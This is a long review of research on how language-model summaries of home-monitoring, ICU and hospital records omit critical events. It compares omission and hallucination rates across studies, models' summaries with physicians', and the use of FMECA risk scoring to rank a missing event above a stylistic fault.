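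The published results also leave out the number of false alarms, which are claims the scoring program flags because they match no event on the list. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a model raised its recall by calling too many readings abnormal.

The study's limits differ from the monitoring service's alarm limits. The study counts a pulse above 90 or below 50 as an event, while the service's alert limits were above 100 or below 55. A pulse of 95 would therefore be an event but raise no alert, and a pulse of 52 would do the reverse. Neither set of limits accounts for a person's usual readings. A systolic pressure of 145 may be a good reading for somebody who usually has 165, while a rise from 105 to 138 could be worth a call but creates no event.

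A more individual standard was partly available, because the dataset includes alerts for 49 participants that the service's monitoring team had confirmed with the households. The models were prompted to highlight these labelled events if the data contained any, but the recall score does not count them, and it does not cover behaviour either. Shukla and colleagues open their paper with the example of a patient who stays in bed for an abnormally long time, but their rules cover only vital signs and would not put that patient on the list.

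Later systems use more context. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) describe an agent (a language model that can use software tools) that looks up a patient's diagnoses, medicines and earlier readings before assessing a new home reading. They built it partly because simple threshold rules flag about half of all readings as urgent.

Fixed limits are still a reasonable starting point. They are easy to apply and reproduce, and a summariser that misses what a one-line rule can find is unlikely to do better with subtler changes. The score does not measure the share of critical events reported, though, because the limits flag some events that would not affect the patient's care and miss some changes that matter.

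### What newer models do with long records

The models in the dementia study are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models read numbers far better. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) gave nine models 45 days of daily data from ten synthetic wearers and 100 questions with known answers. When the prompt contained the whole record as text, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% of the questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 96%. Gemini 4 Neon answered only 82% correctly, mainly because it reached its output limit before answering 18 questions.

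One question was whether the wearer had slept less than six hours on any of the last seven nights. Such a night is a threshold event, like those in the dementia study, and the nine models together answered correctly 96% of the time. They were correct only 44% of the time on whether heart-rate variability had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks. Part of that low score comes from the marking, because the answer key defined "flat" by the same rule as the researchers' own software.

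These results are good evidence that language models can read a long series of numbers, but weaker evidence that they can summarize one well. A question specifies what to look for, whereas a summary requires the model to select what to include. A model that would correctly answer whether the pressure went above 140 may still leave that out of a summary.

Models are also worse at placing an event in time than at computing a value. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on health recordings and let them write code to analyse the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 for calculating statistics but 0.50 for finding when an event occurred, a task on which a naive method scored 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the charts in the dementia study, scored 0.82 and 0.32 on the same two tasks. The summary that moved a high reading from the late afternoon to one o'clock fits this pattern.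 Performance fell as recordings became longer and more finely sampled.

Intensive care is a harder test because some critical events there involve several changes at once. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, replayed stored patient records hour by hour and had models raise alerts. Four of the five models working alone caught 78 to 86% of events in which a single vital sign or laboratory value crossed a limit, compared with 72% for a simple rule. The five models caught between 6 and 22% of declines defined by combined criteria, such as sepsis or worsening organ function, although their tools included calculators for the relevant scores.

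Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. The criteria compare present values with earlier ones, and a model without a maintained record has to work out the patient's course from scratch every hour. Their system, which keeps such a record and divides the work among several agents, caught 98% of the single-value events and 71% of the combined ones. However, it issues alerts, and a one-paragraph summary could still omit some of the events it caught.

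Doctors' judgement is a stricter standard than a list of limits. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with senior physicians, who reviewed whole intensive-care stays before marking the acute problems present at 930 points in time. The models saw only the data up to each point and listed their top five problems. With the full record so far in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro named 31% of the problems the physicians had marked and GPT-5.4 named 35%. A structured memory, which included a permanent log of critical events, raised this to 53% and 57%. But it also raised the share of recommended actions that the physicians had marked as dangerous, from 14% to 30% for Gemini and from 30% to 47% for GPT-5.4.

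*The anatomy of a personal health agent* reports the closest recent test of actual summaries. Five clinicians compared pairs of summaries that combined wearable data, laboratory results and text for 30 people, without knowing which system had written each one. They judged 96% of a specialised agent's summaries comprehensive, compared with 64% of those from the underlying model alone. They saw a risk of mild harm in 15% of the agent's summaries and of moderate or severe harm in 2%. Comparing two summaries helps a reader notice what one of them lacks but not what both leave out, and the study did not check the summaries against a list of events.

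Nobody seems to have rerun the dementia test with models from late 2026. Those models would very probably beat 45.7%, given how well they answer direct questions, but the size of the improvement is a guess.

### Letting code find the events

In several of these studies, ordinary code computes the facts and the language model puts them into words. When Lee and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 to run Python code on the wearable records, its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 71.3%. Kodathala and colleagues built a tool that answers each question with tested code and passes the model a short result. With this tool, accuracy across the nine models rose from 83 to 97%, and an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, improved from 63 to 98%. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training. Code calculates statistics from real series such as weather and energy data, a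 language model turns them into descriptions, and a small model learns from the pairs. On questions about several related series, the small model scored 0.283 out of 1, which is low but better than the 0.203 scored by the general-purpose GPT-5.4-nano.

When a model puts results into words, it can omit a fact that the code got right. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, the tool's output gave 29,680 steps for a week, with a note that the data covered only four of the seven days and that the true total was unknown. Llama-3.3-70B answered 29,680 without the caveat. Ignoring a caveat was the most common error with the tool. The statistics prompt in the dementia study failed similarly. Its input included markers for abnormal values, but most of them were missing from the summary.

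A developer does not have to rely on the model to mention events that a rule can define. Before the summary goes out, the program that lists these events can search the text for each one and add any that are missing, or it can print the list above the summary. Either method would have shown the reader the 177. The same check could also compare peaks and times, which would catch the 188 that became 150.

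Checking readings against a table of limits would not help a resident who stays in bed all day with a normal pulse, unless someone had written a rule for that. The method also does not transfer easily to hospital notes, where the critical event may be recorded in half a sentence of a nurse's entry and there is no such table to detect it.

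## Emergency and hospital record summaries: how often facts are missing and how much harm is expected

Hospital notes have no table of limits to check against, so researchers have asked doctors what the summaries leave out. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this for emergency visits, consultations, patient charts and hospital stays. Their omission figures range from 3.45% to 47%, largely because the researchers counted different things. All four found more omissions than hallucinations, and the doctors who graded the harm judged most of it mild.

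### What each study counted

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 random visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They left out patients admitted to hospital, who would have included many of the most seriously ill. Two doctors in specialist training compared each summary with its note, part by part, and recorded an omission whenever they thought a missing fact was relevant. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and other inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

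The older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote summaries more than 1.5 times as long, but 50% of them still omitted facts that the reviewers wanted.

Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock visits to a family doctor, and changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors reviewed each of the 450 notes. They counted a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and found 191 among 12,999 sentences (1.47%). Omissions were relevant transcript sentences that the note did not cover, and the doctors found 1,712 among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

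The two percentages therefore have different denominators. The 49,590 sentences include everything people said in the consultations, relevant or not. If only one sentence in five was relevant, the notes omitted about 17% of the relevant ones.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' opinions of a summary tool that Epic had built into the record system at UC San Diego Health. Before the hospital put the tool into use, ten doctors tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and found 46 remarks about missing information, 5 about hallucinations or other errors, and 71 favourable ones. These counts cover only what doctors chose to mention, and nobody searched the summaries systematically for faults. Some doctors rated a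 summary positively on the vendor's form and then criticised it in their own words.

The fourth study was a ten-week pilot on a working ward, described in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). François Grolleau and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Each night, their system, MedAgentBrief, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's stay. Every morning, 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the pilot covered 384 discharges, and the physicians used the generated text in 57% of them.

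The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts, most of which they had used, and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The system cross-checked its drafts against the notes and added citations to reduce hallucinations. This may explain the low hallucination rate, but citations do not reveal missing facts.

| Study | Material | Unit of counting | Omissions | Hallucinations |
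|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries | Summary with at least one error | 47% | 42% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 consultation notes | Transcript sentence (omissions) or note sentence (hallucinations) | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 chart summaries | Remark in a comment | 46 remarks | 5 remarks |
| Stanford University | 100 discharge drafts | Draft in which a physician reported an error | 25% | 2% |

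### How 3% and 47% can both be right

A small omission rate per sentence can add up to several omissions in a long document. The transcripts in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 110 sentences, so an omission rate of 3.45% per sentence gives about 3.8 omissions per note (110 × 0.0345).

The share of notes with at least one omission depends on how the omissions are spread. The simplest assumption is independence, meaning that every sentence has the same 3.45% chance of going missing, whatever happens to the others. The chance that a note omits none of the 110 sentences is then 0.9655 multiplied by itself 110 times, or about 2%:

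Share of notes with at least one omission = 1 − (1 − 0.0345)¹¹⁰ ≈ 98%

Counted per note, the omission rate is about twice the 47% from San Francisco, whereas counted per sentence it is about 14 times lower. Most of these omissions were minor, but 286 (0.58% of transcript sentences) were major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or management. By the same formula, about 47% of notes would have at least one major omission (1 − (1 − 0.0058)¹¹⁰). The match with Williams and colleagues is a coincidence, because their 47% covers any relevant omission, in a different kind of document.

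OmOmissions per summary can also be converted to a rate per source sentence. Williams and colleagues list 64 omissions in their 100 summaries. A typical 800-word source note has about 53 sentences, assuming 15 words per sentence, so the omission rate would be about 1.2% per source sentence. A company could truthfully advertise that figure for the same summaries.

Omissions are only approximately independent. A model that drops a whole topic, such as the patient's drinking, may lose the question, the answer and the follow-up question together, which counts as three omitted sentences in one note. Omissions also cluster when some prompts work much better than others. Asgari and colleagues tested one prompt that produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes and a later version that produced none in another 25. Pooling the 50 notes and assuming independence would predict major omissions in about 70%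 of them, but the true share cannot exceed 50% because all the omissions were in the first 25. Such clustering makes the formula overestimate the number of affected notes.

The assumption happens to fit the emergency summaries well. If 64 omissions were spread at random over 100 summaries, about 47 summaries would contain at least one, which is what the reviewers found.

For a nurse or doctor who reads one summary per patient, the most useful figure is the share of summaries that lack a critical fact. None of the four studies measured this directly, although the 47% derived from Asgari and colleagues' data on mock consultations comes close. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), by the Stanford team, proposes a way to measure it. Clinicians list the most important facts of a case in advance, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each one.

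The rates also depend on how closely people check the summaries. The reviewers in San Francisco checked ten aspects of each visit, while the Stanford physicians commented on drafts during their work. The gap between 47% and 25% is therefore poor evidence that the Stanford system omitted less.

### Which facts go missing, and why

In the emergency summaries, omissions were most common in the physical examination findings (20% of summaries), followed by the history of the current complaint (10%). GPT-4 left out 13 abnormal examination findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur, and 8 scans or other images. It also left out 7 symptoms or concerns and 7 details of treatment in the department, mostly consultations with specialists. Some of the missing items, including a possible paracetamol overdose, a known blood clot in the lung and a report of a suspicious injury, would matter to almost any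 later doctor.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern in consultation notes. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem; 35% concerned the medical history, medicines, or family or social circumstances; and 10% concerned the explanations and plan. Hallucinations were most common in the plan in both studies. A reviewer with little time might therefore look for invented content in the plan and missing content in the history and examination.

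Some facts are omitted because they never reach the model. The tool in San Diego could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, and 27 remarks concerned this limit. One doctor complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. Current models accept far more text, so this limit should now cause fewer omissions. But the tool also left out facts from notes that the model had read, such as one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

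epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists three reasons for many of the omissions at Stanford. Some events happened after the system had written the overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes that the system read. In other cases, the model had the information but did not recognise its importance. A better model would help with the last of these, while the other two call for a later draft or access to more of the record.

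The prompt can also greatly affect how many facts a summary omits. In one prompt, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. They later replaced this warning with instructions to include all important negative findings, the dose and frequency of each medicine, and any quantities mentioned. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 in 25 notes, and minor ones from 114 to 74.

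Having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note also failed to reduce errors. Compared with the "life or death" prompt, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The team tuned its prompts on a small set of mock consultations, so the gains from tuning may be smaller with real patients.

### How serious the errors were

In the emergency study, a senior emergency doctor scored the potential harm of each error in the GPT-4 summaries from 0 (none) to 7 (death). A score of 1 meant possible distress or inconvenience, and 4 meant possible permanent harm. Omissions averaged 0.67, hallucinations 0.42 and inaccuracies 0.70. There were only 64 omissions and 48 hallucinations, so the difference between their averages could easily be due to chance.

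The highest score, a 6, went to a hallucinated diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, in a patient who had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the alarm that summons a stroke team, and the other left out a measurement of the pressure inside the eye. No other error scored above 3, including the missing overdose concern and the missing history of a lung clot.

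The hallucination figures need some caution because software had removed identifying details from the notes, leaving gaps. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled a gap with invented text, including the false stroke. A hospital using complete notes would avoid many such errors. Many other hallucinations were follow-up appointments and advice that were not in the original note, and the advice was often appropriate for the patient. Errors like these probably lowered the average harm score for hallucinations.

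Asgari and colleagues graded errors as either major or minor. Their results support different conclusions about a single error than about a whole set of notes.

| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 450 notes | 1,712 | 191 |
| Major errors | 286 | 84 |
| Share that were major | 16.7% | 44% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 64 | 19 |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. This makes clinical sense because an invented diagnosis or treatment can prompt a doctor to act, while many omitted details would not have changed the doctor's decisions. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, which made up 30% of hallucinations. In a negation, the note denies something that came up in the consultation. Denying a symptom or an abnormal finding gives false reassurance, so some of the harm counted under hallucinations also involves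 the loss of a true fact.

Each hallucination is more dangerous, but omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. A hospital that concentrated on hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in these notes uncorrected. The balance can change with the prompt, though. The prompt version that eliminated major omissions still produced two major hallucinations in 25 notes.

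The share of omissions that are major also depends on how many minor ones the reviewers record. If they had ignored half of the minor omissions, the share would have risen from 16.7% to about 29% without any change in the notes. The number of major errors per 100 notes depends less on how many minor omissions are recorded.

At Stanford, physicians graded whole drafts, so their ratings do not separate the harm of omissions from that of other errors. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 drafts and considered one likely to cause moderate harm. That leaves 11 with a potential for mild harm. (The university's article gives this number as 21, but the ratings would then add up to 110.)

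The one moderate rating was for an omission. The draft correctly stated that the patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that a nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A later doctor could have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the treatment. Two independent investigators then judged that the draft posed no risk, so even doctors who knew what was missing disagreed about its importance.

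The omissions were mainly plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis, according to the study as quoted by TechTarget. The researchers considered these omissions relevant to completeness but found that they did not alter immediate decisions. Leaving out diagnostic uncertainty may still matter later, since a doctor who reads a firm diagnosis has less reason to reconsider it.

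Kahl and colleagues did not grade harm, but they singled out a case in which a heart specialist described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe and the summary called it moderate. They classed this as a hallucination. For a reader deciding how urgently the patient needs treatment, however, the effect resembles that of an omission, because the summary no longer shows that the stenosis is severe.

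Other reviewers have found a higher risk of harm. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot in which 18% of 356 AI-written consultation notes had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The average harm score could still be close to zero in such a case, because a few dangerous errors barely raise the average when most errors are harmless.

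### How clinicians' own summaries compare

According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, more than fifteen years of research have shown that conventional discharge reports, written by doctors, are often incomplete or late. An AI summary with omissions could therefore still be an improvement. To find out, reviewers would need to judge both kinds without knowing who wrote which.

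*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians for the same 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo worked from the clinical notes, and hospital doctors checked both sets of summaries against those notes. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions, which averaged 1.75 per summary for the model and 0.86 for the physicians. The numbers of hallucinations were similar.

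The model's errors were on average about as harmful as the physicians', scoring 1.35 and 1.34 on the same scale from 0 to 7. But the model made more errors, and reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall harm score, 0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both scores are below the level for distress or inconvenience. Few errors could have caused permanent harm, six from the model and five from the physicians. Nearly all of these were omissions, so the worst hallucination in the emergency study doesn't show that invented facts are generally the most dangerous errors.

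*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for completeness at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, with one in each pair written by GPT-4o and the other by a physician. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 5 for the physicians, and correctness did not differ significantly. Two raters both said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%.

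Although the median does not show it, 20 of the model's 292 summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, nine lacked part of the management plan and five lacked the diagnosis. The raters did not have the full record, so they may have missed other omissions.

Low scores also deserve attention in ratings of emergency department handover notes, because averages can hide them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, average completeness was only slightly lower for the model's notes (4.00) than for the physicians' (4.16). But the model's notes received a score of 2 in 12 of 150 ratings, and the physicians' notes in only 3.

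By contrast, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found that edited summaries were rated more complete when they began as a model's draft. Junior doctors in New York had ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing their origin. They rated those that began as a model's draft more complete by 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but also found slightly more invented or mistaken content in them, often involving the order of events.

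Length may explain part of the disagreement. The New York drafts averaged 282 words, against 226 for the physicians' originals. In the Dutch study, the model's summaries were less complete than the physicians' and much shorter, at 124 words against 204. The model's summaries never exceeded 176 words, while the physicians wrote up to 966. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote longer summaries of the emergency visits than GPT-4 but omitted no less. The New York result also reflects three minutes of human editing, which the Dutch summaries did not receive.

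Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can bring a model's error rates below those of human authors. They compare their best results with an earlier study, in which human notes averaged one error and four omissions. But in their own experiment, clinicians writing notes omitted less than the model and hallucinated slightly more. This second comparison is more relevant because the same team judged both sets of notes.

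On current evidence, models from 2023 and 2024 usually omitted more than doctors did, though models and doctors may omit different things. April Liang, a physician who took part in the Stanford pilot, recalled a draft that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but was important for the family doctor. She found the drafts most useful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge, but these are also the patients for whom a physician is least able to notice omissions.

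### Expected harm and observed harm

The harm scores in these four studies are doctors' predictions of what an error might do. None of the studies followed patients to see whether an omission had delayed a diagnosis, caused a wrong prescription or led to a return to hospital. Williams and colleagues used old notes, Asgari and colleagues used largely staged consultations, and the San Diego doctors worked in a test system. Only the Stanford drafts contributed to real care, after physicians had edited them. The Stanford study's report of no severe harm is based on the physicians' ratings of the unedited drafts.

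Studies of medical summarisation rarely analyse risks to patient safety. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 papers in which only one did.

Predicted harm may be too high, because a later doctor can question the patient, repeat a test or open the original note, or too low, because a reviewer who knows the missing fact can easily imagine somebody else discovering it. Physicians' impressions were unreliable on at least one point at Stanford, where they thought the drafts saved them more than ten minutes each but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at best.

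The closest evidence from patients concerns summaries that were missing altogether. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days and a 37% higher rate within 28 days. The missing summaries may not have caused the readmissions, since a ward too busy to write them may also provide worse care in other ways. The figures also don't cover summaries that arrive on time but omit one fact, which give the family doctor no obvious reason to call the hospital.

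Severe harm may also be too rare to appear in samples of this size. If none of 100 drafts is severely harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year, a 3% rate would mean 300 severely harmful drafts a year.

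## The Geneva risk analysis: why a missing critical event ranks above a fault of style

The harm scores from San Francisco estimate how bad an error would be if it reached the patient. Risk also depends on how often the error happens and whether somebody notices it in time. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a method from engineering, scores all three. In April 2026, a team in Geneva published a version for summaries written by language models.

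### How the method works

A failure mode is a way a step in a process can go wrong, such as a nurse drawing up the wrong dose. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual procedure. A team from several professions picks a risky process, maps it as a flowchart and lists what could fail at each step, with causes and effects. The team scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores for a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. It then recommends changes to reduce the risks. "Criticality" refers to the ranking, though many hospitals that rank failures call the method FMEA rather than FMECA.

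Laus, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs*, used FMECA at a cancer hospital in southern Italy. Their occurrence scale runs from 1 (once a year) to 5 (several times a day), and their severity scale from 1 (slight annoyance) to 6 (death). A higher detectability score means an error is harder to catch. A score of 1 means staff would catch the error at least 90% of the time before it affected the patient, and 6 means they would catch it less than 10% of the time. An error that happened once a month (2), that staff caught slightly more than half the time (3) and that caused a major injury (5) would score 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The nurses' highest actual score was 27, for contamination of the drugs, and they treated anything above 23 as high risk.

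A failure that is hard to detect can rank above a more severe one. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* describes an analysis of equipment at an institute that trains clinicians on manikins. Video system failure received the highest risk number, even though other failures were more severe, because nobody notices it until someone asks for the recording. Everyone in the room notices when a manikin comes unplugged. An event missing from a summary is also hard to notice, and nobody may ever ask about it.

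### The Geneva framework

*Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) covers 32 studies of language-model summaries. Half of the studies analysed failures, using widely varying definitions, and only one of the 32 analysed the risk to patients.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) assembled a panel of eight experts from several disciplines to build the framework described in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. The panel drew up a list of failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and adapted the three FMECA scales to five points each. The final list has 14 failure modes, grouped into categories. Reviewers then independently marked up 36 discharge summaries that the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the real hospital records of four patients.

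The reviewers worked in two rounds and agreed more in the second. Their agreement reached "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. They rated the framework's usability 79.2 out of 100 and were confident in their assessments.

These results concern the framework more than the model. They suggest that several reviewers can find the same faults and score them similarly, which is useful because the Stanford doctors disagreed about the missing antibiotic details. But the sample averages nine summaries per patient, so it provides little evidence about the quality of other patients' summaries. The reviewers may also have agreed more in the second round partly because they already knew the four cases. The paper's abstract does not name the 14 failure modes or give their risk scores, so it does not show whether omissions rank above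 faults of style.

A shorter list from *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* shows how missing content and wording can overlap.

| Failure mode | Meaning | What happens to the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A required element is absent | It is missing |
| Polarity error | A positive finding becomes negative, or the reverse | Its opposite replaces it |
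| Semantic overinterpretation | The text makes a stronger clinical claim than the information supports | The wording changes it |
| Misclassification | A relevant element appears in the wrong category | It is present but misplaced |
| Unsupported addition | The text adds information without support | Nothing is missing |

Misclassification is the closest to a fault of style, because the summary still contains the fact. The study grades severity separately, as low, medium or high, so an omission can be anything from unimportant to dangerous. *AI Scribe Risk Awareness* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a presentation on emergency medicine, describes a particularly worrying type of omission, in which the model leaves out "discordant data". Facts that don't fit the rest of the case are often the ones that should make a doctor reconsider the diagnosis.

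Expert panels can overlook omissions too. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams list possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The Geneva panel was partly protected against this because it also used the literature, where omissions are a standard category.

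Incident reports are an imperfect check because an omission that nobody notices goes unreported. A panel that estimates occurrence from reports will therefore score hidden failures too low. The antibiotic teams' severity scores, however, may have been too high. Most were between 5 and 7 out of 10, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome. The Geneva severity scores are also predictions and could be too high for the same reason.

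### The argument in three premises

The three scales help to set out why a missing critical event should rank above a stylistic fault:

1. A missing critical event can change treatment or delay it.
2. The summary gives the reader no sign of the gap.
3. A stylistic fault is visible and leaves the facts recoverable.

The missing event therefore scores high for severity and detectability, and the stylistic fault scores low for both. The argument leaves out how often each error occurs, so it compares one missing event with one stylistic fault and does not show that omissions do more harm in total.

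The first premise is almost true by the definition of a critical event. The claim that readers act on the summary without learning of the event some other way does need evidence. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, warns that summaries may leave out critical information and so jeopardise decisions. Fitzgerald cites a 2025 study, NOHARM, in which omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severely harmful errors that language models made. That figure is not specific to summaries, and Fitzgerald's examples are missing actions, such as failing to investigate a possible heart attack. The figure also partly reflects how common omissions are, so it can't show that a single omission is worse than another error.

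The second premise is most likely to hold when the reader has only the summary. Occasionally an omission is visible in the summary itself, as with BT-45's impossible oxygen readings. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians looking for omissions without assistance caught 50.4% of them, which would score a middling 3 for detectability on the Italian scale. A nurse who has no access to the source and no reason to suspect an omission would probably do much worse.

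The third premise has some support from expert opinion. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) found that accurate content predicted experts' overall ratings, while layout did not. Missing information was the most common error. But the ratings reflect what experts value rather than what happens to patients, and the premise fails for some faults of style.

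### Scoring a missing event and an awkward phrase

Suppose a panel uses five-point scales on which 5 is always the worst score. It considers a summary that omits a new blood clot in the lung, which is a rare error, and one that contains an awkward phrase, which is a very common one. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Fault | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
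| Missing blood clot | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Awkward phrase | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Awkward phrase, scored by a second panel | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The first panel ranks the missing clot well above the phrase, even though the omission has the lowest possible score for occurrence. The second panel gives the phrase one more point for severity, because it slows a busy reader, and one more for detectability, because some readers skim past it. As a result, the phrase has the same score as the omission, which is rarer but catastrophic. Laus and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method.

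The cause is that the scales are ordinal, so their numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Any other numbers in the same order would be just as valid, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. If the panel labelled the top level of severity 10 instead of 5, the missing clot would score 40 and the second panel's phrase would still score 20. If it made the same change to occurrence instead, the phrase would score 40 and the clot 20.

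The scores on the Italian scales are not proportional to the quantities they represent. An error that happens every day is 365 times as frequent as one that happens once a year, but its occurrence score is only four times as high. Death scores six times as high as a slight annoyance. Because the scores are only labels, multiplying them does not make sense, unlike multiplying real frequencies by real probabilities of harm.

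*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) examined the practice in the car industry, and Shebl and colleagues list four objections from the engineering literature. Two are about the possible products. With ten-point scales, 1,000 combinations of scores give only 120 different products, so 88% of the values from 1 to 1,000 never occur, while 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. Five-point scales have the same problem, with 125 combinations and 30 different products. A score of 20 can arise in nine ways, including the two in the table.

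Another objection is that the same small change in one score can change the product by very different amounts. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, with severity first, both come to 192, but adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216. The remaining objection is that comparing products requires an estimate of how much extra frequency would be as bad as one more point of severity, which the scales do not provide.

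A low risk number can also hide a doubtful severity score. After the Italian hospital introduced formal double-checking, the nurses' risk number for inaccurate dosing fell from 24 to 3. Since the number is a product of scores that can't be below 1, their average severity score must have been about 3 at most, one step below "minor injury". That score is doubtful because Laus and colleagues note that chemotherapy errors can be fatal, and double-checking can make a wrong dose rarer or easier to catch but not less toxic.

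Averaging harm scores relies on the same questionable arithmetic. In *AI-Generated Discharge Summaries in Clinical Practice*, doctors rated the potential harm of uncorrected errors in heart patients' letters at 2.16 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). This average could also hide a few dangerous errors.

Hospitals still multiply the scores, as Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues did in a children's department (*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, 2026). A panel could instead keep the three scores separate and review every failure with the highest severity, however rare. Both panels in the example would then deal with the missing clot first. The top severity level needs a careful definition, because a panel that imagines the worst outcome of every error would put nearly every error there.

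### When wording or excess detail hides an event

A change that an editor might regard as a matter of wording can omit clinical content. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested how well summaries reflected particular terms when researchers substituted words in radiology reports. The models did best with disease names, where GPT-5-mini failed 8.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 11.7%. But they failed in 24 and 27 of the 46 cases involving the word "suspicious". A summary that turns "a suspicious nodule" into "a nodule" reads well and mentions the finding, but it omits the word that signals a need to investigate.

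Ambiguity is a harder case. If a summary reads "He had chest pain after a fall, which has resolved", a doctor can't be sure whether the pain has gone. A careful reader may notice the ambiguity and ask, but one who immediately assumes the pain has resolved has no reason to. Poor ordering can have a similar effect, as BT-45's confused timing of a resuscitation suggests. Premise 3 does not hold for such faults, because the reader may miss an event even though the summary mentions it.

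A summary also fails when too much detail buries an event. Hospital records already have this problem. In the viewpoint article quoted by EHRIntelligence, Goodman counts their "lengthy cut-and-pasted content" among the design faults that contribute to clinical errors. A summariser that included almost everything to avoid omissions would not solve this problem.

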